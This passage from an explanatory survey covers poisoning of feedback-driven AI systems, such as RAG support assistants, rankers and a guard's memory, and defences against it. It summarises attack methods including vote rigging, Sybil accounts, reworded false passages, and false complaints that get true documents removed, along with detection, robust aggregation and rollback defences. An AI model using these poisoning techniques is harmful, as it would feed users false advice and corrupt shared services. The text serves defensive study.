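An operator can also look for signs that several accounts belong to one person. Xiong and colleagues traced who had first put money into each reviewer's blockchain account. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, belonged to groups with a common source of funds. In the largest groups, many accounts also gave the same scores with the same labels to one agent after another. A shared source of funds doesn't prove fraud, since an honest company might fund all its employees' accounts. But if the flagged ratings were all fake, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum had no genuine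 ratings, as did 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains.

The router company could compare payment cards, devices and sign-up times. If it found that the five accounts shared a card, it could count them as one customer, which would raise the mean to 0.5. Xiong and colleagues recommend this kind of cap on each person or funding source. A cap is less harsh than deleting the votes, because a family or office that shares a card still counts as one customer.

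Voting patterns can also give an attacker away. On Chatbot Arena, one proposed test calculates how likely a user's votes $x_1,\dots,x_n$ would be if the user were honest:

$$T(x)=-2\ln\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid\text{honest})$$

A large $T$ means an unusual pattern. The researchers flagged users whose pattern would be expected from fewer than 1% of honest users. If attackers were well under 1% of users, most of the people flagged would be honest, as with the content filters. The test caught attackers who voted at random when their target wasn't on screen, but it missed those who copied the public ranking.

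*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested more ways around such defences. Suspending users who kept giving the same answer removed 80% of the benefit from one simple attack, but attackers could evade it by voting randomly. Against another attack, the pattern test worked well until the attacker made about a fifth of the votes look normal. Detection accuracy then fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the ranking gain. To counter attackers with many accounts, the researchers also tried discarding surprising votes, whoever cast them. Even the strictest filter left the best attacks with a gain of six or seven places. On a support site, such a filter would also discard the first honest complaints that a popular article had gone out of date.

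Online shops face a similar problem with shilling, in which fake customers rate products to change what the shop recommends. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first picks out suspicious users with behavioural tests that need little computation. A language model then checks whether the products each of these users rated make sense together. The detector worked against six kinds of attack and also some that weren't in its training data.

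Attackers are improving too. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025) generates fake customers with varied, realistic histories, which promoted products more strongly than earlier attacks and were harder to detect. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Vo and Nguyen, 2026) uses one AI agent to direct others that switch roles as they promote a product, which made typical detectors less effective. *IndirectAD* (2025) includes tests with only five fake users, or 0.05% of the total. An existing detector didn't rate its fake profiles as more suspicious than real ones.

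These detectors depend on each account having a history of ratings. An account whose only rating is a thumbs-down on a baby monitor article gives them almost nothing to analyse, and many honest customers' accounts look the same.

### What happened when search engines trained on dishonest clicks

Search researchers have tested medians and trimmed means against dishonest feedback in federated online learning to rank. In this design, each client, such as a hospital, trains its own copy of a ranker on its users' clicks. It keeps the clicks private by sending only the new model weights to a server, which combines the clients' weights into a shared ranker.

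Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, simulated ten clients, with one to four of them malicious. In the simplest attack, malicious clients clicked on irrelevant documents and ignored relevant ones. With two malicious clients, this did serious damage if the honest users' clicks were noisy, but much less if honest users clicked only on relevant results. The researchers compared four ways of combining the clients' updates:

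| Rule | What the server does | Result against flipped clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its neighbours | Mostly worked with 20% or more malicious clients, rarely with 10% |
| Multi-Krum | Averages the updates closest to their neighbours | Similar, but weaker than Krum when clicks were very noisy |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the extreme values of each weight and averages the rest | Some benefit at 20% and 30%, poor above that with very noisy clicks |
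| Median | Takes the middle value of each weight | Some benefit at 20% and 30%, none at 30% or 40% with very noisy clicks |

They also tried attacks that alter the model weights directly. One, called Little Is Enough, makes changes small enough to look like normal variation, and it usually did less harm than flipping clicks. Fang's attack calculates weights that pull the shared ranker in the wrong direction while getting past a particular defence. It made the defences less effective, especially Krum and Multi-Krum.

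Krum and the median made the search results worse when there was no attack, probably because these rules discard honest updates from clients whose users are unusual. Wang and Zuccon give a similar warning about the trimmed mean. Operators rarely know whether an attack is under way, so they would have to accept worse results all the time. *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Wang, 2024) reports similar results on further datasets.

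Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, take a different approach in RankGuard, which has no central server. Users send their models directly to one another, and each user's software tests an incoming model on that user's own past clicks. For each past search, it calculates how much better the new model explains the clicks than the current one does. If $\bar X$ is the average improvement over $|Q|$ searches and $s_X$ is its standard deviation, the new model gets the weight

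$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(4\sqrt{|Q|}\,\frac{\bar X}{s_X}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from KTO's formula. A model that explains the clicks much worse gets a weight near 0.

The researchers simulated 100 users, 20 of them malicious. These scores, from one dataset with reliable clicks, measure the quality of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1. The IPM attack sends updates that point in the opposite direction to honest learning.

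| Defence | Flipped clicks | Little Is Enough | IPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| RankGuard | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| No sharing, own clicks only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Perfect knowledge of who is malicious | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The trimmed mean worked fairly well against flipped clicks but was worse than no defence against Little Is Enough, even though the researchers configured it for the expected number of attackers. RankGuard performed nearly as well as perfect knowledge in all three columns. An attacker who knew a user's whole click history could evade RankGuard until the researchers changed it to test each model on a random fifth of that history.

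Unlike clients in these systems, who send model weights, the router assistant's customers send single votes. The company holds all the votes and can see which account cast each one. The attackers in the simulations tried to make every search worse, whereas someone who wants to hide the baby monitor article has no reason to harm anything else. RankGuard might well accept a model whose results had changed only for that one question, because most users have never asked it and have no clicks to test it on. Honest clients were always a majority in Wang and Zuccon's tests, but honest customers may not be a majority of those who vote on an obscure question.

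### Keeping feedback with the person who gave it

The company could instead let a rating change only what the rater sees. The five false votes would then hide the baby monitor article only from the attacker's own accounts. Creating more accounts wouldn't help him, and he would have to hijack a customer's account to affect that customer's answers.

The drawback is that customers no longer benefit from each other's feedback. In the table above, users who relied only on their own clicks scored 0.33, compared with 0.42 for safe sharing and 0.09 for sharing without any defence while others were flipping clicks. But the users who scored 0.33 had each made 300 searches by that point. A router customer may ask two questions a year, and feedback on those would almost never improve a later answer.

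Sharing feedback only within an organisation is a reasonable compromise for assistants that companies buy for their staff. Colleagues ask similar questions, and outsiders can't rate the answers. A malicious insider still could, and each rating counts for more in a small firm than in a pool of thousands of users. The provider could also apply feedback to everyone once users in several unrelated organisations have given the same feedback. An attacker would then need accounts in several organisations, but honest feedback on uncommon problems would rarely spread beyond the firm that gave it.

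This kind of limit is easy to apply to ranking scores and stored corrections, which the software can look up separately for each user or organisation. It is much harder to apply to ratings that train the language model, because everyone uses the same weights. The operator would have to train and store a separate version of the model, or at least a separate set of adjustments, for each organisation.

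## Containing, tracing and removing poisoned feedback after it gets in

Some false feedback will get past any screening at entry. Until somebody notices, the router company's assistant has to answer well even when it retrieves the firewall correction. After a customer complains, the company has to find the correction and undo all its effects.

### Letting stored feedback advise but not decide

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, attacked a guard's memory through its feedback loop. The guard, Membrane, decides whether a language model should answer or refuse a request. It isn't a question-answering system, and no users gave ratings in the tests. Membrane learns from pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. After each pair, a language model decides whether to add, change or delete an entry in the guard's memory. Each entry lists the conditions for refusing a kind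 of request and for allowing harmless requests that resemble it.

The guard first learned from 80 clean pairs. The researchers then added poisoned feedback, either to make the guard refuse harmless requests or to make it allow harmful ones. One attacker controlled the feedback but couldn't see inside the system. A stronger one wrote entries straight into the memory. These are the results with 20% poison:

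| Error the attacker wants | No poison | Poison through the feedback loop | Poison written directly | Written directly, but with a low weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests allowed | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.8% | 15.4% | 32.1% | 10.8% |

The error rates are all consistent with a test of 240 requests of each kind. If the test was that size, the rise from 2.1% to 2.5% is only one more error.

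The attack through the feedback loop had little effect because poisoned entries rarely reached the guard. Searches returned them only 2.3% to 7.5% of the time. A critic (another call to a language model) then checked whether each retrieved entry applied to the request and removed 33% to 40% of the poisoned ones.

Entries written directly into the guard's memory were retrieved more often, in up to 9.2% of searches, and wrongful refusals tripled. But the guard still allowed almost no harmful requests. Choi and colleagues attribute this to how the guard uses retrieved entries, which serve as background for its decision and can't override its own judgement.

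A support assistant could treat customers' corrections in the same way, but it would probably gain less. A language model's training data covers a good deal about which requests are harmful, so the model can check a bad entry against what it learned. That data won't cover a new router, so if the firewall correction is the only text on the subject, the model has nothing better to use, even when the correction is labeled non-authoritative.

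The low weight in the last column multiplies an entry's similarity score by 0.1 if nobody has vetted its source. On Membrane's scale, two unrelated texts have a similarity of about 0.5, so a perfect match with the low weight scores lower than an irrelevant entry at full weight. In practice this is close to deleting the entry. The low weight also wouldn't stop the first attacker, because entries from the normal feedback loop keep their full weight. An operator who gave all customer feedback the low weight would hide the honest corrections too, as Karunanidhi found with a milder version of the rule.

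### Asking about each passage separately

A RAG system normally puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single false passage can discredit the true ones, as CorruptRAG's texts do. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which retrieves ten passages and asks the model the question separately with each one. The model replies "I don't know" if the passage is irrelevant. The software then combines the answers.

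For multiple-choice questions it takes a majority vote. Short answers are harder to combine because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing. So the software extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those whose count is at least

$$\mu=\min(0.2\,n,\;3)$$

where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The model then answers the question a final time using only the surviving keywords, without any passages.

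One poisoned passage can change only one of the ten answers, so it can add at most one to the count of any keyword. Suppose seven passages produce an answer about dropped connections, six recommending a firmware update and one recommending that the customer switch off the firewall. The threshold is 1.4, so a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept, and the firewall advice is removed. But if five or fewer passages produce an answer, the threshold is at most 1 and every keyword is kept. The model then has to choose between true and false keywords without the passages.

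For longer answers, a second version of RobustRAG combines the model's next-word predictions by adding up the probabilities from the separate passages. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one passage has only a limited effect on the total.

This design allows a mathematical guarantee. For each question, Xiang and colleagues work out every answer the system could give if one of the ten passages contained any text whatsoever, and they certify the question if all of those answers are correct. With the model Mistral-7B and questions about recent news, they certified 71% of the multiple-choice questions and 38% of the short-answer ones. These figures are the minimum accuracy under any such attack. In an actual PoisonedRAG attack on the short-answer questions, the keyword version answered 72% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 15%, compared with 16% and 80% for an undefended system.

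Without an attack, the keyword version did as well as ordinary RAG on these questions (71% against 69%). It did worse on short biographies, scoring 64.8 out of 100 against 78.4 for ordinary RAG, though the version that combines predictions reached 71.2. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as ordinary RAG. The guarantee weakens as more passages are poisoned and disappears when five of the ten are.

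The method can also discard valid corrections that a system should learn from. If six old manuals show the reset button on the side of the router and one customer correctly reports that it is now on the back, the threshold is again 1.4, so RobustRAG drops the customer's answer. Keywords also work better for names than for instructions, since "leave the firewall on" and "switch the firewall off" share their most important word, "firewall".

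### Looking for passages that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses the answers only to choose passages. An entailment model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The software then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives the model those passages in full. This preserves much more information than a list of keywords.

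The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o-mini and ten retrieved passages, one of which contained a planted instruction. The attack hit either the top-ranked passage or the lowest-ranked one. For Natural Questions the figures are the percentage of correct answers, and for biographies they are scores out of 100:

| System | Natural Questions, no attack | Attack on first passage | Attack on tenth | Biographies, no attack | Attack on first passage | Attack on tenth |
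|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG costs almost nothing when there is no attack, and it largely fixes the weakness with long answers.

Its guarantee holds if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents. The chance that a malicious document gets through then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. If the software never made a mistake about contradictions, it could tolerate malicious documents as long as they made up less than half of the total.

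For $m$ honest documents, the theorem requires the detector's chance of finding a false contradiction between any two of them to be below $1/(2m)$. That limit is 6.25% for eight documents and 1.25% for forty. The paper's contradiction detector gets about 9% of the cases in a standard benchmark wrong, though not all of those errors are false contradictions. For the number of documents people actually use, the measured results are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

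ReliabilityRAG is also a poor match for feedback poisoning because, when two consistent sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents. This makes sense for web search, where companies have spent decades making the top rankings hard to manipulate. But an attacker who can rate documents may be able to change the ranking easily. Suppose only two passages produce an answer, one recommending the firmware update and the other recommending that the customer switch off the firewall. They contradict each other, so each forms a set of one, and ReliabilityRAG keeps the higher-ranked passage. Under FLAIR's rules, one good rating was enough to put the firewall reply above every unrated passage.

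*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated calls to the language model by comparing embeddings. It retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and represents each group by its combined embeddings. It then looks for the group that is closest to more than half of the others. Groups without poison should cluster together, so this group is likely to be clean. The language model then receives a weighted average of the group's embeddings.

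The guarantee applies only if more than half of the groups are clean. One poisoned passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, so the default settings cover only one poisoned passage. Even then, the guarantee limits how far poison can move the combined embedding but doesn't ensure a correct answer, because two opposite instructions about a firewall, for example, may have very similar embeddings.

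PRA-RAG did well in tests with about a fifth of the passages poisoned. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 46% to 1%, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 61% to 60%. With Vicuna-7B, accuracy without an attack fell much further, from 67% to 53%. CorruptRAG succeeded in at most 6% of cases with any of six models on any of three question collections. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG on the same collection.

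### When most of the passages are false

All of these methods need honest passages to outnumber poisoned ones. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, measured what happens to ordinary RAG when they don't. For each of 2,982 questions, a language model wrote six passages that supported the same false answer in different words, much as six Sybil accounts might submit the same correction. The researchers then gave each answering model the same ten passages for a question: the six false ones, two that supported the true answer, and two fillers.

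| Model | Correct with clean passages | Correct with six false passages | Attacker's answer | No answer | Some other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7% | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.4% | 14.6% | 17.4% | 48.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.9% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.9% | 13.9% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6% | 12.3% | 16.1% | 48.3% | 23.3% |

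(Some of the "other" answers from GPT-OSS-120B were simply cut off by a length limit, and the strict scoring makes all the models look less accurate than they are.)

The attacker's chosen answer appeared only about a fifth of the time, even when he had six passages against two. But the models also lost more than half of their correct answers, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop customers from getting the right advice.

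Rewording the false passages made the attack much more effective. In a smaller test with 500 questions and Qwen2.5-72B, six near-identical copies produced the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time, while six reworded passages produced it 22.8% of the time. A filter that compared the words in each passage caught all of the copies but none of the reworded versions. Blocking duplicate corrections would therefore push an attacker towards rewording, which a language model can do for almost nothing.

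Lee and Kim didn't test the defences that combine separate answers, but ReliabilityRAG's rules suggest that it would make this situation worse. The fillers would produce "I don't know" and be excluded. The six false answers agree with each other, so they would form the largest consistent set, and the software would discard the two true passages, which ordinary RAG leaves in the prompt.

An operator might do better by counting contributors instead of passages. RobustRAG can already group passages and produce one answer per group, although Xiang and colleagues grouped them by search rank. If the router company grouped corrections by account, five reworded versions of the firewall advice from one account would count once. An attacker with six accounts would still get six groups unless the company noticed that the accounts belonged to the same person.

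### From a complaint to the text that caused it

These defences leave the false text in the knowledge base, where it can mislead the next customer. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) present RAGForensics as the first system that traces a wrong answer in RAG to the poisoned texts behind it. It relies on users pressing a button to report wrong answers.

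Suppose a customer asks why her connection keeps dropping, the assistant tells her to switch off the firewall, and she reports the answer. RAGForensics runs her question through the same retriever and gets the top five texts. It gives a language model each text separately, along with the question and the reported answer, and the model judges whether the text is meant to induce that answer. The instructions tell the model to ignore its own knowledge and whether the answer is correct. The model gives a short explanation and then a yes or no.

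If the model flags two of the five texts, RAGForensics sets them aside and searches again to retrieve the next two texts in the ranking, which the model also checks. This repeats until RAGForensics has found five texts that don't support the reported answer. It then removes all the flagged texts from the knowledge base. Repeating the search matters because an attacker may have planted more texts than one search returns.

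Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on three attacks, including both versions of PoisonedRAG, and three question collections. For each combination, they gathered 50 wrong answers that the attack had caused. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RAGForensics classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of the texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean texts and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. It did about as well when the attacker planted 40 texts per question. Accuracy was at least 96.4% against attackers who knew the method and added to their texts either the correct answer or a sentence claiming that the text would lead to the correct answer.

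Many wrong answers are the language model's own mistakes rather than the result of an attack. To tell the two apart, RAGForensics removes the texts it identified as the cause and runs the question again. If the assistant gives the same wrong answer, RAGForensics classifies the error as unrelated to an attack. Zhang and colleagues then correct the error by adding a true text, written so that the retriever will find it for that question.

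The test separates errors that come from the documents from errors that come from the model, but it doesn't reliably distinguish attacks from accidents. A legitimate but outdated manual would look like poison, since removing it changes the answer. If an attacker's ratings had trained the model to recommend switching off the firewall, removing documents might change nothing, and RAGForensics would wrongly rule out an attack.

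It would also miss much of an attack on the ranking, because it examines only texts that the retriever returns. It could find the old staff reply about firewalls, but not the votes that promoted the reply or the firmware article that other votes had removed from the results. Zhang and colleagues also note that their method can't trace attacks that cause random wrong answers instead of a chosen one.

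### Cutting out a sentence instead of a document

Deleting a whole text can discard good information. A help article might contain nine accurate sentences and one false one that the software added from a customer's comment. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) try to find the exact words responsible.

One tracing method depends on a log. Whenever the assistant answers a question, the software saves the question, the answer, the identity of each document, where each passage began and ended, and the exact text that went into the prompt. After a complaint, the software masks suspicious stretches of that text and runs the saved prompt again. If the wrong answer disappears, the masked words were probably responsible.

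Cui and Liu's method works from the saved prompt, so it can investigate an answer even after the documents or their ranking have changed. RAGForensics repeats the search in the current knowledge base, so it may not find what the original answer was based on. Cui and Liu tested their method on two question collections, five kinds of attack and six models. They report that, of the methods they compared, theirs had the best overall balance between finding the poisoned words and not flagging too many others.

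Masking one passage is less informative when several passages make the same false claim, because the others can still produce the wrong answer. Cui and Liu list this among the difficulties of tracing. An attacker who submits the firewall correction several times in different words would create this problem.

### When the complaint is the attack

Both methods start from a user's report, which is itself a kind of feedback. An attacker can report a correct answer as wrong.

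Suppose he asks about dropped connections, gets the correct advice to update the firmware, and reports it as wrong. RAGForensics looks for texts that support the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true. It therefore flags the firmware article, the release notes and an honest customer's correction, and keeps searching until it has five texts that don't recommend the update. A more accurate judge would flag the true texts more thoroughly. The check for innocent errors wouldn't catch the mistake, because removing the true texts will probably change the assistant's answer, and the check counts that change as evidence of poisoning.

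This could do more damage than a dishonest rating, because a one-star rating in FLAIR mainly lowers a document's ranking for similar questions, whereas removal takes the document away from every user. The attacker also doesn't need to write any text or get past an acceptance gate.

Nobody appears to have tested such an attack. Zhang and colleagues used only wrong answers caused by a real attack, so their low error rates don't measure performance on false reports. Cui and Liu assume that users report honestly, and they explicitly exclude adversarial feedback from their threat model.

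The obvious safeguard is to confirm that the reported answer is wrong before tracing it. Someone at the router company could check the answer, or the software could compare it with a manual that customers can't change. The company could also limit automatic removal to texts that came from customers, so that a complaint about the firmware article would go to a member of staff. The honest correction could still be removed automatically, because it came from a customer.

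Hiding a blamed text is also safer than deleting it, because the company can restore it after a review. But an attacker could still get a true text hidden for as long as the review takes. If the company leaves the text visible and it is poisoned, it keeps misleading customers until the review ends. The choice depends on the text. Two days without advice to switch off a firewall does little harm, even if the advice is right for some people, but hiding the only instructions for a security update could be serious.

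### Records that make removal possible

Removing one false correction may not remove its effects. Say the attacker submits the firewall advice on Monday, and the software rewrites it as a help entry. On Tuesday the assistant uses the entry in an answer, a customer approves the answer, and write-back saves it. On Wednesday the assistant uses Tuesday's answer to write another, which is also saved. If the company deletes the help entry on Thursday, two saved answers still contain the advice, and neither has the attacker's name on it.

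To clean this up, the company needs records that it started keeping before the attack:

| Record | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|
| The account that submitted each item, and whoever approved it | Find the attacker's other corrections and ratings |
| The time of each change | Work out which answers could have been affected |
| The original comment and every later version | Restore an entry that false feedback changed |
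| The stored items that each new item drew on | Find the saved answers that came from a false correction |
| The ratings used in each training run | Work out which versions of the model to replace |

With the fourth record, the software can follow the links forward from the false correction to everything that came from it. The list may be long. If each saved answer contributes to just two later ones, five rounds lead to 62 suspect answers. Many will be harmless, because an answer based on five passages may have taken nothing from the false one. It would make sense to regenerate the suspect answers without the false text and compare the results, instead of deleting them all.

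Earlier versions matter because feedback can change or remove existing text as well as add to it. Choi and colleagues point out that damage to Membrane is reversible because its entries are readable and an operator can delete them one at a time, but this applies only to entries that an attacker adds. An update in Membrane overwrites the old entry, and a deletion physically removes it. If poisoned feedback led to either, the operator could recover the good entry only from a saved copy.

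Operators also need a full history of ratings. FLAIR stores only a short list of recent ratings, without the raters' identities, but an operator could record every rating and who gave it in a separate log and build FLAIR's list from that log. The operator could then rebuild the list without the ratings from the attacker's account. In the earlier example, this would return the firmware article's vote from −0.05 to 0.90.

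Subtracting a false rating is harder in EvoRAG because each rating's effect depends on the facts' scores when it arrived, and those scores depend on all the ratings before it. To remove one rating exactly, the operator has to restore the scores from before it arrived and reapply the later ratings in order.

The same procedure works for a whole knowledge base if the company saves dated copies. Suppose the attack began on 1 June, the company discovered it on 20 June, and customers submitted 400 honest corrections in between. Restoring the copy from 31 May removes the poison at once but also loses those corrections. The company can then recover them by replaying the log without the attacker's submissions. It should not simply copy back answers that the assistant saved during those weeks, because some of them may have drawn on the poison.

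The copies must go back as far as an attack might stay hidden, which could easily be months for a false answer to an obscure question. These records also reduce users' privacy, which is partly why DECO avoids explicitly linking conversations to users. A random identifier for each account could be a reasonable compromise, since it would let the company find everything from one account without showing whose account it was.

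### Ratings that have already trained the model

Deleting a rating from the log doesn't remove its effect on a model that has already trained on it. In a simple form of training, the model's weights $\theta$ change at each step according to

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t;b_t)$$

where $b_t$ is the batch of examples used at step $t$, $L$ measures the error on that batch, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Each change depends on the weights that the previous steps produced. If a false rating was in the third batch, it altered the weights for the fourth, which altered the effect of the fourth batch, and so on to the end. So the company can't calculate the false rating's contribution afterwards and subtract it.

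A company can restore a version of the model from before the ratings entered training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or retrain from that version without the false ratings. Restoring is quick but loses what the model learned from honest users since then. Retraining keeps the honest feedback but takes another training run, and it works only if the company has kept the old weights and knows which ratings came from the attacker. Further training on good examples may weaken the false answer, but the company would have no simple way to confirm that it was completely gone.

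The company can make the damage easier to contain by using the ratings to train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that it can detach from the model. Removing the adapter undoes everything the model learned from the ratings and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. But the adapter combines the effects of honest and false ratings, so the company still can't remove only the effects of the false ones.

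Choi and colleagues compared adapters with stored entries, using the same guard and the same clean interactions. They tested the guard on harmless requests that look harmful, such as those in the XSTest collection. The guard refused 16.0% of these requests without either method, 9.1% with stored entries, and between 26.9% and 52.5% on average with adapters, depending on which attacks had been in the training data. An operator can also delete stored entries one at a time. The comparison covers only one guard, which doesn't answer questions from documents.
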